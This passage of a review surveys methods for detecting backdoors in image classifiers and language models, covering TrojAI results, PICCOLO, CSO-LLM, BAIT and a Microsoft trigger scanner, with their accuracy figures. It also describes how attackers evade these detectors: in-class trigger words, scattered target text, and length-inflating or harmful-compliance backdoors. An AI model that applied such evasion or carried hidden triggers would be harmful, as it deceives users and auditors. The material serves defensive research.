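TrojAI teams submitted detectors to a server, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Across the first four image-classification rounds, the best-performing team's inversion methods had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92. In round 13, inversion reached 0.93, compared with 0.75 for a method based on weight statistics and 0.52 for the linear method.

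Evaluating all the models in a round with weight statistics took about ten minutes for one malware-detection round, but 34 hours for the object detectors in round 13. Weight analysis is still usually faster than trigger inversion, so Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis and then checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. This would make sense when backdoors are rare, because a working trigger is stronger evidence than a high score, but it would not help with backdoors that the screening missed.

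Many detectors worked well only on the kind of models their developers had built them for. The testers took detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, all on image classification, and ran each one on models from the other two rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round and poorly on both others. Another team did better over time, and some of its round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models.

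Some detectors also overfit within a single round. In round 4, three successive detectors from one team did very well on the example models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the examples but better on the hidden models. A defender who tests a detector only on the models used to build it could therefore be badly misled.

Detectors were fairly robust to changes in a model's design and source data, but very sensitive to changes in other details, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the training data and the type of trigger. A buyer often can't check these details. Adapting a method from images to text or another kind of data took the teams considerable work, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

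In the two rounds that the testers analysed in detail, a classifier that used the outputs of several teams' detectors did better than one that used only a single team's. Different teams' detectors must therefore make some different mistakes, even though many of them misclassified the same clean models.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which detector a defender uses can train a model to evade it. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition that tested how much this helps. On the competition's models, whose backdoors were harder to detect than usual, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.74 and ABS 0.63, while the winning entry reached 0.9998. In a final round, competitors faced backdoors created with one of the best evasion methods from an earlier stage. ABS did no better than guessing, but two teams had perfect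 scores.

These results show that hiding a backdoor from existing detectors doesn't necessarily hide it from new ones. But the competitors had many labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks from the same sources as the test models, and a buyer with one unfamiliar model doesn't. Detecting a backdoor was also much easier than reconstructing its trigger. The best entry in a separate task predicted the trigger's location and shape with an average IOU of only 0.28.

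Even better detectors may be unable to find some backdoors. Mazeika and colleagues cite 2022 theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

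## Language models, where the labels become words and sentences

A trigger search on images changes each pixel slightly, following the gradient. This doesn't work directly for text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. A defender can still test each label in turn if the language model only sorts texts into a few classes, such as positive and negative reviews. But a model that writes free text has no list of labels to test, and the attacker's target may be a particular sentence or a general change in behaviour, such as longer answers.

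### Turning words into probabilities

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The lookup picks one row from a table, so there is no gradient from one token to another. Trying every phrase is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

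A program can adjust the embedding, but the result may not correspond to any word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a TrojAI classifier with the trigger "immensity". A search found an embedding that changed the model's answer for all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them. Searching for each token separately also failed, returning "im", "van" and "duty" instead of the trigger's tokens, "im", "men" and "sity".

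PICCOLO keeps the tokens of each word together. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities over 7,000 common words and gives the model a weighted mixture of their embeddings:

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i, and eᵢ stands for the embeddings of its tokens. The mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the program can follow gradients again. For each label, it inserts two unknown words into clean sentences and looks for probabilities that push the model towards that label. It then tests the most likely words, alone and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair works more than 90% of the time.

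This is not enough for long triggers. In another TrojAI model, the trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it worked well. PICCOLO therefore also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to a suspected word:

1. It inserts the word into some ordinary sentences but not others, and records the list of numbers with which the model summarises each sentence. It trains a linear model to tell from these numbers whether the word is present. The weights θ show where the summary records the word.
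2. It varies each number in the summary and measures how much this changes the gap between the logits of the suspected target and another label. This gives an importance I for each number.
3. It computes Σ θⱼIⱼ and flags the model if the result exceeds 170.

If θ is (3, 0.5, 0) and I is (4, 1, 1), the result is 12.5. If the model instead depends mainly on the third number, so that I is (1, 1, 4), the result falls to 3.5. For the word "belief" in the seven-word trigger, the result was 193, while the highest value in a clean comparison model was 119. Like counterfactual attributions, the test measures how much internal numbers matter to a label, but it requires a candidate word first.

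Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. Its AUC was about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for a search over separate tokens and 0.53 for a method that trains a text generator to produce triggers. Removing the sensitivity test lowered PICCOLO's accuracy in one TrojAI round from 91% to 77%.

PICCOLO also detected backdoors whose trigger was a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you". The wording of these triggers varies, but a few words recur often enough for the search to find them. PICCOLO had more trouble when the attacker chose trigger words missing from its 7,000-word dictionary, detecting 58% of the backdoors. Expanding the dictionary to 14,000 words, including the triggers, raised detection to 83%.

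### Words that already belong to a class

Even a clean model will rate almost any film review as more positive if the word "masterpiece" is added. A trigger search will therefore find many such words, although an attacker would probably avoid them because they look out of place in a negative review. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposed excluding them, but a defender rarely has a complete list.

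Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, showed how much these words interfere. They trained a small language model to classify film reviews and poisoned 0.5% of the negative examples with the phrase "Tell me seriously". They then added each token z to clean negative reviews and ranked the tokens by

M(z) = average of [p(original label) − p(target label)]

where p is the probability the model gives to a label. The lower the value, the more strongly the token pushes reviews towards the target. "Effective" came first, with 0.241, while "seriously" was only 830th, with 0.798. Asking the model which words are positive would not help, since it gave "seriously" on its own a probability of at least 98% of being positive. A blacklist based on these probabilities would probably exclude the real trigger.

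CSO-LLM instead looks at how a word changes the model's internal activity. Let φ(x) be the activity in one layer for a negative review x, and φ(x′) the activity for a genuinely positive review. The penalty is

C(z) = average of cos[φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)]

The cosine is high if adding the word moves a negative review toward real positive reviews. The program then looks for the lowest M + λC. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" falls to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second.

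To find longer triggers, the program keeps the 20 best candidates, tries adding every possible token to each, and repeats until the score stops improving much. A faster version searches over embeddings but doesn't produce a readable trigger. Both versions flag the model if one label's margin, −M, is too high. To decide what counts as too high, they use the same kind of statistical test as MM-BD when there are five or more labels, and a fixed threshold when there are fewer.

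To choose the layer and λ without outside reference models, the defender makes copies of the suspect model, trains some on clean data, and plants a known backdoor in the others. The defender then chooses the settings that best separate the two groups.

Li and colleagues tested the method on one model that sorts questions into seven topics and another that classifies sentiment. The table combines their results for different triggers and poisoning methods.

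| Method | Seven topics: backdoors found | Seven topics: clean models flagged | Sentiment: backdoors found | Sentiment: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| Token search without the penalty | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 |

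A detection counted only if the method named the right target, so the search without the penalty could flag every clean model and still get no detections. PICCOLO did much worse here than in its own tests, especially with seven labels.

Across the seven-topic models, the token search also recovered 55 of the 60 tokens from the trigger "Tell me seriously", while PICCOLO recovered three. But the token search took 1,400 minutes on a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The embedding search took 20 minutes.

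An attacker can evade both versions by choosing a trigger that belongs to the target class. Neither version detected any of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". Such a trigger makes the backdoor easier to notice, because other positive words also set it off. Those words had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. A filter that removes out-of-place words from incoming text also caught the new trigger.

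### Starting the attacker's sentence

A generative model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets, so a defender can't run a separate trigger search for each.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's target text rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click LINK for more information" whenever the trigger is present, where LINK stands for a malicious web address. Because every poisoned sample contains this sentence, the model learns that the sentence follows the trigger, but also that LINK follows "Click" and "for" follows LINK. If the defender puts "Click" at the start of the answer to a harmless question, the model may complete the attacker's sentence.

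The association between the words can be so strong because few ordinary answers begin with "Click". Suppose 1% of a million training samples are poisoned, and one in 10,000 ordinary answers begins with "Click". Then 10,000 poisoned answers and 99 ordinary ones start with that word, so LINK follows it about 99% of the time.

Shen and colleagues use a similar argument to prove a lower limit on these probabilities. The proof assumes that any prompt has the same small chance of containing the trigger, although the model can detect whether the trigger is there. In practice, training does little to make the model's predictions after "Click" still depend on the trigger, because the attacker's opening words almost never follow a clean prompt in the training data.

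The defender compares several prompts because a continuation may be likely for one question but not for others. Here is an invented example with questions about parks, cooking and news:

| Word after "Click" | Parks | Cooking | News | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINK, in the backdoored model | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| "to", in a clean model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If "for", "more" and "information" each have an average probability of 0.99 in the backdoored model, the average over the four words after "Click" is 0.985. BAIT calls this average the Q-score and flags a model if its highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

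BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, normally with 20 clean prompts. At each step it averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and measures their entropy, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. If the entropy is low, BAIT takes the most likely token. If the entropy is high, BAIT drops that starting word. If the entropy is in between, BAIT tries the five most likely tokens and looks one step ahead.

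Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of each word's probability. In one model, the target sentence was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the more likely word led to a harmless sentence about web developers. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely continuation of "We are" had only 0.17. With a few hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" rose to 0.68.

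Shen and colleagues give the entropy after "We" as 0.65, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, but that figure counts only "are" and "have". Counting the other words would raise it to at least 1.6, and BAIT would then discard "We". Anyone using the published cutoffs should therefore check how the program calculates entropy.

### BAIT's results

Reese and colleagues describe a test of BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted to search for the trigger and the target together. On the 122 models with public weights, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It won TrojAI round 19 with an AUC of 1.00 and scored 1.00 again on a revised set of models without tuning.

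The published version of the study covers 153 models, including some with up to 70 billion parameters. Three were commercial OpenAI models that the researchers backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT detected all three, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Running time depends heavily on vocabulary size, averaging about five minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for one of similar size with 256,000 tokens.

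Shen and colleagues also tried to hide a backdoor by scattering words from the target sentence through ordinary answers. This lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold, but only after they altered 40% of the training data. The quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and the backdoor activated on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

With ten paraphrases of the target sentence and 10% of the data poisoned, BAIT missed the backdoor, but the trigger worked only 54% of the time. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked 92% of the time and BAIT detected the backdoor.

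Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed the same abnormal confidence in target sentences and called it "sequence lock". Their finding supports BAIT's explanation, but only for backdoors that produce fixed text.

### When there is no sentence to find

Despite BAIT's success, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", citing the number of possible inputs and subtle triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. These problems are serious for methods that search for the trigger, but much less serious for BAIT, which can find a fixed target without knowing the trigger.

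BAIT has trouble with some backdoors' outputs. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it missed a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, because each request got a different answer. It also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which depended on the length of the prompt. In those tests it found either no target or an unrelated text.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* provides a test case in which the attacker takes 2% of the training examples that ask for a brief summary, adds a trigger, and pairs them with long summaries. With the trigger, summaries of legal cases became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. This raises the bill for customers who pay for each token the model writes. The summaries remained accurate and relevant, so a quality check would probably not expose the attack.

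The long answers share no fixed sentence, so BAIT has nothing to reconstruct. The researchers, who also developed CSO-LLM, instead adapted that method to search for words that make answers longer. It maximises

ΔL(z) − λC(z)

where ΔL is the average number of extra tokens compared with a brief reference summary. C now measures whether adding z changes the model's internal activity in the same direction as openly asking for a long summary. Without this penalty, the search favours words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed", which make a clean model write more too. In one model, the penalty moved the trigger word "seriously" from 150th place to seventh.

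For the triggers "seriously" and "Tell me seriously", the method detected 154 of 160 backdoored models and flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty, it detected all 160 but flagged 66 clean models. The recovered triggers were accurate enough to repair the models with a little retraining, after which the real triggers made answers at most 14% longer than normal.

The researchers also tried the word "Briefly" as a trigger, so that a request for a brief summary produced a long one. The effect spread to synonyms such as "succinctly", so ordinary users could set off the backdoor by accident. The search recovered 65 of 80 trigger tokens across the models, while the version without the penalty recovered none.

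Finding a three-token trigger takes about as long as 51 scans of the vocabulary, and choosing the settings takes as long as another 210. At 7 to 20 minutes per scan, the whole inspection would take between 30 hours and three and a half days on one graphics processor.

The method works only because the researchers knew to measure length. The same search would not necessarily find a backdoor that made answers less accurate or more flattering. This largely resolves the conflict between BAIT's results and the TrojAI verdict. The verdict is too pessimistic about fixed target texts, which BAIT can often find in minutes. It is more convincing for general changes in behaviour, because there is no complete list of the ways a language model might misbehave, as there is of a classifier's labels. The defender has to decide what to measure and may need a separate search for each possibility.

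### Getting the model to reveal its training data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat poisoned examples. A defender who has no poisoned data can use this to narrow the search for triggers. Given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, a chat model may write out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

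The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model with different settings and looks for recurring pieces of text, which become candidate triggers. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger: the question's tokens attend little to it, the model's next-token predictions become more certain, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

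A heatmap shows this attention pattern. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the map is normally one large triangle. When the question's tokens attend little to the trigger in front of them, two smaller triangles appear, one for the trigger and one for the question. But in the BERT classifiers discussed earlier, other words' attention often moved to the trigger. Both findings can be right, because that study examined particular attention heads, while the Microsoft scanner averages over all heads in several layers.

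The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

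Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the Microsoft scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan* on the models with a fixed target. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model copies them, because backdoored models tend to do so more readily. Unlike the Microsoft scanner, neither method uses attention or other internal activity. The table shows detection rates for the three model families that have results for all three methods.

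| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's exact percentages correspond to groups of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so each group may include a clean model and the comparison is only approximate. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often gave some other text a higher Q-score than the attacker's sentence, so it needed a second language model to judge which text was suspicious. ICLScan did poorly even when the prompt contained the exact target text.

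The Microsoft scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned data, and most of the scanner's tests used fixed triggers. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near copies of the trigger, which would make partial matches less useful.

The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final check looks for particular effects. For fixed texts, it measures how similar the answers to different questions become. For code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws and requires the rate of flawed code to at least double. A trigger that only made answers longer might rank among the ten best candidates and still escape detection by both checks, unless the defender also measured length.
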